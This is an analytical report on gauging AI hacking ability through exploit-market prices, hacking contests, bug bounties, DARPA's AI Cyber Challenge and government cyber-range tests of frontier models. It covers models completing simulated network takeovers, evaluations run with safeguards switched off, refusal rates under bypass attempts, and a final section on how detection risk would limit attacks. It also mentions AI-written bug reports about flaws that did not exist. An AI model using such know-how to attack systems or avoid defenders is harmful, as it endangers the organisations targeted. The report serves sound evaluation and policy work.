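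An exploit's price also depends on whether the buyer requires it to work reliably. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux zero-day to a US agency. The agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. A different agency had offered $10,000. All three prices were for the same flaw, so the differences between them don't reflect how hard it was to find.

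### Offers and sales

Zerodium, a broker founded by Chaouki Bekrar, published a price list in November 2015. "The first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly," Bekrar said (Security Affairs, *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*). Two months earlier, he had offered $1 million for an iPhone hack (Hackett, 2015, *Jailbreaks wanted*). Fortune (2016) covered his next increase.

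Others then outbid him. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* gives two rounds of offers from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) describes Operation Zero's offer, and *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* describes one from Advanced Security Solutions. Zerodium's 2019 prices come from Paganini (2019), and Apple's come from Apple. In the table, "zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to do anything.

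| Date | Buyer | Product | Top offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone takeover, limited-time offer | $1 million |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone takeover from a distance | $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | Full access to an iPhone | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Full chain, iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click chain | $2.5 million for Android, $2 million for iPhone |
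| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Full chain, iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain sent by text message | $9 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone | $20 million |
| November 2025 | Apple | Zero-click chain | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the early offers don't clearly require a zero-click attack. They also show only the maximum offers; Operation Zero's range started at $200,000, a hundredth of the headline figure.

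A broker can get publicity by advertising a huge sum, and loses nothing until somebody delivers. Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, told CPO Magazine that $20 million was "an irrationally high offer". Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, explained the gap differently. According to SecurityWeek, he said his rivals probably paid more than their lists suggested and hadn't updated them. The two $20 million offers may not be independent. In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk, along with the operator of a broker called Advance Security Solutions for helping him. That broker is apparently the newcomer that made the other offer.

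Actual sales can also exceed the list price. In March 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for the tool that unlocked the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. The tool required physical access to the phone, yet it cost nearly twice what Zerodium was then advertising for a remote attack. Some difference is natural, because the FBI was the final customer and in a hurry, while Zerodium's price was what it offered researchers.

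Apple's top reward was $1 million until late 2025, well below the brokers' offers, but the two pay for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* explains that a government wants exclusive use of an exploit and expects the seller to keep it working. A researcher who reports a flaw to the software's maker has no upkeep to do. Some researchers will also accept less money from Apple because reporting to it is legal and respectable.

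### From price to difficulty

In 2016 Bekrar himself said that sophisticated iPhone exploits were about 7.5 times harder to develop than Android ones, and that this was why he paid up to $1.5 million for iPhone exploits and $200,000 for Android ones. The prices have exactly that ratio, so he may have based the figure on his price list more than on any measure of difficulty.

Three years later, Zerodium was paying more for Android exploits than for iPhone ones. By Bekrar's reasoning, iPhones had gone from 7.5 times harder to hack than Android phones to a fifth easier. CERT-EU (2019) took the new price partly as a sign that Android's security had improved. That was reasonable, but brokers also had too many iPhone exploits. One told Vice that "we're starting to refuse some of them". In May 2020, MacRumors' *Zerodium Temporarily Stops Purchasing iOS Exploits Due to High Number of Submissions*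 (2020) reported that Zerodium had stopped buying some kinds. High prices may have caused the glut by drawing more researchers to iPhones.

Suppose one serious attempt to build an exploit costs c and has a chance s of producing something saleable, and the seller wants a payment r for legal and other risks. The seller then needs a price of at least c/s + r. If the exploit is worth v a month to the buyer and should last T months, the buyer will pay at most v × T. The price lies between these limits, but only c and s measure how hard the hacking is. Prices follow difficulty closely when many sellers compete, because competition pushes the price towards the lower limit.

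The price of a phone exploit can rise even when the phone is no harder to hack. Suppose an attempt to develop an exploit costs $1 million and half of all attempts fail, so a team spends $2 million per success on average. Three teams will sell to a certain government, which values the exploit at $5 million, and competition keeps the price near $2 million. Then the government goes to war. It now values the exploit at $20 million, and two of the teams stop dealing with it for fear of prosecution. The third can ask for almost $20 million, nearly ten times the earlier price.

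Something like this may explain Operation Zero's offer. The company attributed its increase to "high demand on the market" and said that its customer was a non-NATO country. It made the offer a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Western researchers had strong legal reasons not to sell to a Russian firm. Phones had also become harder to hack, and the list price doesn't show how much of the increase came from each cause.

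Resale can also raise or lower an exploit's price. A broker who plans to sell one exploit to five governments can pay the researcher more than any single government would. But each extra customer makes exposure more likely, so a buyer who suspects resale should pay less.

The number of sellers who accept an offer is better evidence of difficulty than the size of the offer. If a broker offers $2 million for an exploit and turns sellers away, some of them must be able to make it for less than $2 million. If nobody accepts an offer for years, either the work costs more than the offer or nobody trusts the buyer. Apple has said that no one had ever shown it a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the feature that screens new programs on a Mac, and it now offers $100,000 for one.

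### What the Russian broker paid Peter Williams

The fullest public record of a broker's recent payments comes from a theft at Trenchant, a US contractor that sells exploits to the American and allied governments. Trenchant grew partly out of Azimuth, the firm that sold the FBI its iPhone tool. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian who rose to be Trenchant's general manager, copied at least eight "cyber-exploit components" from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker, which the Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. For part of that time he oversaw Trenchant's investigation into the leak.

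He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent company $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in restitution he already owed. Prosecutors had sought $35 million, Zero Day reported.

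Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) sets out the terms from the court record. Williams signed a separate contract for each item. The first, in 2022, was for about $240,000. One in December 2023 was for $2 million, and one in June 2025 was for $500,000, split into an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. The broker paid only after checking that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. In one case Williams also agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

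The contracts together were worth up to $4 million, but Williams received $1.3 million, less than the value of the $2 million contract alone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Even a signed contract can therefore overstate what the seller is paid. Williams may have received more than $1.3 million, because the court record describes that sum as upfront payments and doesn't give a figure for later ones.

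The court record calls the $2 million price "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised, but that bounty ranged from $200,000 to $20 million, so almost any price would be consistent with it. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* divides the $1.3 million by eight, gets about $162,000 per exploit, and treats this as evidence that brokers pay far less than they advertise. That conclusion is too strong, because prosecutors described the goods as components, and the public documents don't say that any of them was a complete exploit chain for a phone.

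The case is even weaker evidence of how hard the exploits were to make. Williams had no development costs to recover, and he told the court he was in financial difficulties, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He estimated that just two of the eight tools had cost Trenchant $35 million, almost nine times what the Russians had promised him for all eight. Williams also noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

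### Has AI moved prices?

Williams signed his last known contract ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so his sales can't show how the newer models have affected prices. The clearest evidence from 2026 is in the bounties software makers pay, which have both risen and fallen.

By March, Google's Chrome team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The company then cut its standard payments for Chrome flaws. It raised its top Android reward, for a zero-click attack that gains a lasting hold on the security chip in its Pixel phones, from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The code-hosting site GitHub sharply reduced its public bounties in July, according to 程's *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (2026). Apple capped how many reports researchers can submit, but its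 top reward was still $2 million in August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

These changes fit the idea that AI has made ordinary flaws cheap but left complete attacks on the best-defended products expensive. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues similarly that the market keeps repricing whatever remains scarce, though AISLE sells AI bug-finding and has an interest in the answer. But Google had a second reason to pay less for Chrome flaws. Its own models were finding so many that outside reports had become less useful to it, which would be a reason to pay less even if finding flaws had become no easier for outsiders.

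Posted prices can also lag behind changes in how hard hacking is. When Apple doubled its top reward, it said its new defences were hard to get past, including a memory protection that had taken five years to develop. In May 2026 three people at the security firm Calif, working with Mythos Preview, got around that protection on a Mac. They reportedly had a working exploit five days after first finding something interesting. The exploit gives full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so it would be only one part of a zero-click attack on a phone. That may be why the top reward didn't change, or Apple may not have revised its list.

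There is much less evidence about what governments pay. d'Antoine thinks AI is changing their market, but she gives no prices. She uses "half-day" for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet but that somebody else will probably find soon, because AI models are searching the software so heavily. A half-day works as well as any other zero-day, but only for a short time, and the buyer can't be confident that nobody else has it.

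If she is right, a falling price could give the misleading impression that hacking has become cheaper. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million and lasts two years, or about $83,000 for each month of access. AI then halves the price and cuts the lifetime to six months. Each month of access now costs about $167,000, so a customer who always needs a working exploit pays twice as much. A customer who needs it only once, to get in and plant something more lasting, pays half as much.

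### What a price adds to a benchmark

An exploit's price, unlike a benchmark score, helps show which attackers could already have bought what a model makes. Suppose a phone exploit chain actually sells for $2 million, and a model can build an equally good one for $10,000. RAND's OC3 attackers, with budgets of up to $1 million, could not have bought the chain, so the model gives them a new capability. An OC4 group with $10 million could have bought it, so the model saves that group a little under $2 million per chain, plus any time it would have spent finding a seller. For any attacker who can use the market, the most a model can save in money on each exploit is its purchase price.

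Buyers also require qualities that a test may not measure. Crowdfense's director told Vice in 2019 that more iPhone chains were for sale but not all were "intelligence-grade". An exploit that works one time in ten might count as a success on a benchmark, but an agency with one chance to hack a foreign minister's phone would not want it.

Agencies can use this evidence much better than outsiders can. The NSA's 2012 contract with the French exploit seller Vupen is public, but the price is blacked out. The agency knows that price, and should also know which offers it turned down, how often exploits failed on delivery and how long the others kept working. If sellers began offering it more exploit chains for phones at lower prices, with the same guarantees of reliability and exclusivity, that would be strong evidence that AI had made the work easier. The agency would probably see this long before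 any broker changed a public price list.

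## Hacking contests and bug bounties as tests of AI

Hacking contests measure skill more directly than exploit prices do, because every team gets the same problems and the organisers publish the scores within days. Since 2025, AI developers and researchers have entered their systems in many contests designed for people. Bug bounties test skill on real software, and the software's owner decides whether a reported flaw is genuine.

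### How a contest problem works

In a *capture the flag* (CTF) contest, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a security problem they have built into a program, website or file. A team scores by submitting the flag. In the usual format, called Jeopardy, many contests lower a problem's point value as more teams solve it, so the hardest problem can be worth ten times as much as the easiest.

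CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), written by a member of a Brazilian team, describes a good example from the qualifier for DEF CON CTF, one of the hardest contests. Players received photographs of paper strips covered in hexadecimal digits, which were fragments of internet traffic. They needed an administrator's login cookie, but the strip with its eight characters was missing. They had the checksum of the packet that contained the cookie, a 16-bit number computed from the packet's contents. Once the team had reconstructed the rest of the packet, the checksum cut the possible cookies from 16⁸, about 4.3 billion, to 34,800, few enough to try. A former student thought of using the checksum, and an AI agent worked out the exact time, which the calculation required as an input.

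Solving this takes real knowledge of networks. But the players knew that a solution existed, and they didn't have to hide thousands of failed logins. At 50 attempts a second, trying every cookie would take about 12 minutes, and a well-defended company should notice the attempts.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares contest problems with paid security testing. Contest programs are usually small, while a client's system can have millions of lines of code. A contest player knows at once whether a flag is right, but a tester has to work out whether a page that looks exposed is public on purpose. A tester who strays into the wrong system can also do serious damage, not just be disqualified like a player who breaks the rules. These differences make contests easier for AI than real networks.

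Models may also have learned from published solutions to old problems. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents solved 14.4 per cent of published problems but only 6.3 per cent of new ones from live contests. The new problems may have been harder, but the agents could not have memorised the answers to them.

### Results in live contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. The table below combines some of Claude's results with those in Shapira's article, Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, and 유's (2026) Korean report, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

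| Date | Contest | AI entrant | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | picoCTF, for high-school students | Claude | 297th of 10,460 teams | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | AI vs Humans | Best AI agent | 20th of 403 teams | Shapira |
| 2025 | Cyber Apocalypse | Best AI agent | 20 of 62 problems, 859th place | Shapira |
| April 2025 | PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier | Claude | No problems solved | Anthropic |
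| June 2025 | Airbnb's contest for technology firms | Claude | 15 of 30 problems, 39th of about 180 teams | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Hack The Box's NeuroGrid | Best AI-assisted team | 32 of 36 problems; a human team solved all 36 | Help Net Security |
| Early 2026 | BSidesSF | Veria Labs' AI system | All 52 problems, 1st of 688 teams | Shapira |
| July 2026 | Codegate final | Korean research agent | 18th place | 유 |

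The results depend heavily on how hard the contest is. Claude beat 97 per cent of the teams in picoCTF but couldn't solve anything at PlaidCTF a few weeks later, although about 70 per cent of the teams there also solved nothing. Anthropic reports that at Airbnb's contest Claude solved 13 problems in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days.

BSidesSF gives a better idea of progress, because Include Security's author played in both years and didn't think the problems had become much easier. Only the winning team came close to solving every problem in 2025, but 16 teams solved them all in 2026, and the top ten had fully automated the work. The author came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that the same player without AI would have come about 75th in 2026. Speed decided the winner, and Veria Labs was fast because it ran several models on each problem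 at once.

In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono argues that Jeopardy leaderboards increasingly measure how much AI a team can pay for. That makes them less useful as a baseline. In Hack The Box's main 2026 contest, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams. At Codegate, the research agent placed 18th in a final that CTFtime lists as having 20 teams, but it was competing against people who had AI too. 유 reports that the winner's success depended on combining several AI models. The agent's rank can therefore mislead as a comparison between AI and unaided humans, and stronger models have come out since July.

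Contests that ban AI could preserve a baseline for how well people hack without it. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids everything from autonomous agents to automatic code completion. Organisers can't easily enforce such a rule online, so the most trustworthy baseline would come from events where everyone plays in one room on machines the organisers control.

A few contests have live opponents. In an *attack/defence* contest, each team runs the same flawed service, attacks the other teams' copies and repairs its own. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, students keep a network running while the organisers' hackers try to break in. Claude came sixth of nine in a regional round in 2025. It could never log in to one server, because logging in started a text animation of an aquarium that filled its working memory and made it lose track of its task. In 2026 a defence team of up to 32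 Anthropic agents came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Two of the human attackers it faced were directing their own AI agents. These scores are for defending and don't measure how well an AI attacker hides.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which people couldn't help their systems at all. It used real open-source software. A similar DARPA contest in 2016, before language models, had used programs written for the event.

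*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest analysis. Its authors include members of the winning team and of the company that helped run the contest, so they had good access but also an interest in how the contest looks.

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the 2025 final. Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. For about 143 hours, their systems searched projects such as curl and Wireshark for flaws that the organisers had planted, most of them modelled on old flaws. The organisers also supplied *harnesses*, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test, so the systems didn't have to work out how to reach that code.

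A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a patch. It could earn another point for judging whether an automated warning about the code was correct, and up to seven for correctly grouping everything it had submitted about one flaw. Most of these rewards shrank by up to half as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied the score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing if 90 per cent of its submissions were accurate, and 13 per cent of its score if only 40 per cent were.

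The contest tested finding and repairing flaws, but no part of it required the attacker's next step, which is writing an exploit that takes control of a machine.

Two sets of results from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge have been published. Carney's slides from the August 2025 announcement, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the teams had found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). The organisers then recounted the planted flaws and got 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched. These later figures are right, since Zhang and colleagues list all 63 flaws individually. DARPA's page describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

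The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and the later study lists 25. Most of the 25 are crashes, exhausted memory or arithmetic errors. Two are buffer overflows, a type that attackers can sometimes use to take over a program.

Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of about $152 per task as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on an automated warning, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 on computing and models, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw they collectively found. That figure overstates the cost per flaw for a single system, because the teams duplicated one another's work. Team Atlanta, the winner, spent about $103,000, and its score implies that it proved at least 40 flaws, so it paid at most about $2,600 for each. These sums all exclude two years of engineers' wages.

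### What the scores hide

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, while the security firms Trail of Bits and Theori scored 219.4 and 210.7. Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from its system staying in operation, while those from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through. Another system crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

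An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws when given plenty of computing power and the right harnesses. The contest systems found 22 that it missed, which the study attributes mostly to language models. That 22 is therefore a better measure of what AI adds than the 54 flaws the systems found in total.

For 15 of those 22, the systems examined a recent change to the code instead of searching the whole program. That is much easier, but criminals do something similar when they study patches.

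Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running an early-2025 model, the planted flaws and proof of each one. Its patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic test, but human reviewers found that the patches for 20 of those flaws were wrong. Some only stopped the crash and left the underlying mistake in place. Automatic scoring can confirm a crash far more reliably than a repair, so tests that rely on it will tend to overrate AI as a defender.

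### Software nobody had rigged

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to search important software with no planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, by the time the paid search ended in March 2026. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 a flaw, though the prize money doesn't show what the searches cost.

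The teams first had to change their systems to produce reports that made sense to people as well as to a scoring program, and to handle a wider range of inputs than the contest had given them. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices because it had only the devices' machine code to work from. Results on open-source projects may therefore overstate what these systems can do against closed-source products.

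### What bug bounties add

In a bounty programme, researchers attack a company's real products without knowing whether there is anything to find. Because the company checks each report, an accepted report is better evidence than a developer's own count of flaws, although a company that pays by severity has a reason to rate flaws as minor. Bounty rules usually require researchers to stop once they have proved the flaw, so bounties give little evidence about what an AI system could do after getting in.

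In June 2025 an AI system built by XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform. The company's staff checked its reports before sending them. The leaderboard adds up points from many companies' programmes, so a system that finds hundreds of moderate flaws can outrank a person who finds a few serious ones. The ranking was still an early sign that AI could find flaws in products that people had already searched, and that the products' owners would accept those flaws as real.

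People were sending Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, long, confident reports, written with AI, about flaws that didn't exist. He said that fewer than one in 20 of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real flaw, and he closed its bounty programme at the end of January 2026. If each report takes an hour to check, that is at least 20 hours of work for every real flaw.

Glasswing's findings held up far better when outside reviewers checked them. Some of the gap comes from better models, and some from the people using them. Anthropic had experts, tools for testing each finding and a reputation to protect, while many of the people writing to Stenberg apparently couldn't tell whether their reports were true. The bad reports are therefore evidence that in 2025 AI mostly helped people with little skill sound like experts. A would-be attacker in the same position would have wasted time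 on nonexistent flaws.

That evidence is dated, because newer agents can test their own findings and need little hacking knowledge from their users. Shapira cites an earlier laboratory test on 40 flaws that had earned bounties, in which the best agents found only 12.5 per cent unaided but could exploit 67.5 per cent. Mozilla's results with Mythos suggest that finding flaws is no longer such a weak point.

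### How far contest skill carries over

People who favour open testing argue that the contest and bounty community includes hackers as skilled as any agency's staff. That is easy to believe when the task is finding and exploiting flaws. Carnegie Mellon University (2025) reports that its team had just won the DEF CON final for the ninth time in 13 years. The two groups also overlap, since some staff at the private exploit firm that RAND studied had worked for governments.

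If the claim is right, outsiders can learn something about the top tier of attackers without access to secret information. A leading agency can presumably hire people as good as contest champions, so the champions' results are a rough minimum for what its exploit writers can do. An AI system that solves only problems the champions can also solve probably adds little to the agency's skill, though it may save a lot of time. A system that solves problems the champions can't might add more, unless the agency has methods the champions don't know.

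The reply is that state hackers do a different job. The contests described here award points for flags, flaws, patches and working services, and none of them penalises an attacker for being noticed. Attack/defence players do learn a little about concealment, and Debono complains that the results of these contests often depend on who is best at disguising programs or automatically copying rivals' exploits. But everyone in these contests expects an attack, and they end within days.

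Professional testers come closer, because companies hire them to break into working networks, sometimes without warning the defenders. They still have the client's permission and must stay within agreed limits.

Contests and bounties can therefore help fill in the invented table's column for getting a working exploit, but not the one for reaching the data once inside. New kinds of contest could help with the second column. Debono's company, OtterSec, is offering $100,000 to support formats that still work when everyone has AI. One such format could put defenders on the network and cancel a team's flag if they noticed the team, which would show whether AI agents are easier to catch than people.

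## Public tests of AI models on exploit tasks and simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, started in 2023 by questioning chatbots. It then moved on to capture-the-flag problems, the kind of puzzle used in hacking contests, and now builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for models to break into. It has had to keep making the tests harder because models keep reaching the top of the scale.

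### Puzzles and exploit tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can't be used to compare them or measure how much better the next one is. No model could solve AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag problems before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Meserole told Congress that it was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking problems.

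OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 per cent on a harder test, ExploitGym. As with old contest problems, the model may have memorised published answers to the first version, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, 39 per cent is the better guide to what an attacker could do with a flaw announced last week, and it still means a lot of working exploits for software that many people haven't patched yet.

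Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use. This used to matter little because older models got stuck early. But AISI and Irregular, a testing lab, found that since November 2025 the newest models can make good use of limits 10 to 50 times larger. A score from a limited test can therefore greatly understate what a model could do for a real attacker, who can choose a higher limit.

### How long a task a model can complete

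AISI tries to put models on a scale that doesn't stop at 100 per cent. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent. That length is the model's *time horizon*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

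In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model moves the second estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50 per cent success rate, so its horizons are longer than AISI's, but they are growing at a similar pace.

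This scale also has an upper limit, because the method only works if models fail some tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap, so AISI could not find the task length at which its success rate drops. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

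Meserole told Congress in June that the latest models were in line with long-term trends and should have surprised nobody, but AISI had found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of its trend lines. Part of Meserole's evidence was a programming test on which researchers had forecast a score of 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored about 80, and Mythos scored 93. That cut failures from about 20 tasks in 100 to about 7, but the test is a poor way to detect a jump because scores near the maximum of 100 have little room to rise.

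### The 32-step network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small company. It has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and spans four *subnets*, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network, and the builders left weaknesses along the route for it to find. Testers count the steps each run completes and plot the average against the tokens used, up to 100 million.

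In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The average therefore doesn't show the change that matters most to an attacker, that some runs now succeed from start to finish. It also counts easy and hard steps equally.

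A few weeks later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier version and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in a joint American and British test, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

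| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
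| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says it has stronger security and no planted route. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate Windows domains for its offices, administrators and laboratories. The model gets a computer on the network but no password, and must recover the stored password code of the research domain's chief administrator.

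*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested them by experiment and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The range took five months to build, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks twice as long by the time such a range is ready. A range designed to be slightly too hard for today's best model would therefore be out of date when it opened.

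The result has large caveats. A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected machines without first hacking the outer ones. Zero Energy therefore mostly tested what a model can do once it is inside. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

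AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But such safeguards may hold hackers back for only a few months. In July AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open-weight model released in October, matched Mythos, a leading model from June, on three new, better-defended ranges. Neither could complete AISI's hardest range. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

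### Two commercial testers

Irregular's main test, FrontierCyber, gives a model 226 goals to reach on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a phone. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, and it sells its services to the AI companies whose models it tests, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

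Irregular grades the goals by how hard it expects them to be, but the grades did not predict the results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 14 per cent of the easy goals, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra reached 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Neither model reached any goals in the top grade, "elite". If experts can't predict which tasks will be hard for a model, a claim that a model can't attack some kind of target needs to be backed by a test.

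In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does a lot of work for the US military and intelligence agencies, compared 18 American and Chinese models. Half of each model's score was for finding flaws in compiled programs, and half for how far it got through a Windows network, both with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen took the results from the network's logs and sensors, so false reports of success earned no points.

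Claude Mythos scored highest, with 80 points out of 100, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. All but one of the models got into the network, and four took full control at least once, but only Mythos did so without a password. The flaw-finding half showed that results on planted flaws can be misleading. Most models did very well on a small program with a planted flaw, but only Anthropic's best models spotted a previously unknown flaw in a large piece of real software, and only Mythos 5 could exploit it.

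The ranking of the other models is less informative than it looks, because Booz Allen gave them no extra software. When it connected a Claude Sonnet model to an attack *harness*, which supplies tools and memory, the model did about as well as Mythos, and attackers can build harnesses too. A low score may also reflect refusal, since one OpenAI model refused a task that required stealth while its cyber-tuned version carried it out. The firm concludes that the United States must urgently develop AI for both attack and defence, work that contractors such as Booz Allen would be paid to do. That financial interest is a reason for some caution about its forecast that within six months most of the models will be able to run a whole attack, though AISI's results point the same way.

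### What happens when someone is watching

None of these tests shows how well a model avoids getting caught. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but nobody reads the alerts or responds. A real security team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack.

A small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5 per cent chance of detection, and detection ended the attack, only 19 per cent (0.95³²) of otherwise successful runs would finish. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 6 in 10 to about 1 in 10. With a 1 per cent risk per step, it would still succeed more than 4 times in 10. Nobody has published the real detection risk for any model, and it could matter more than all the differences in the table.

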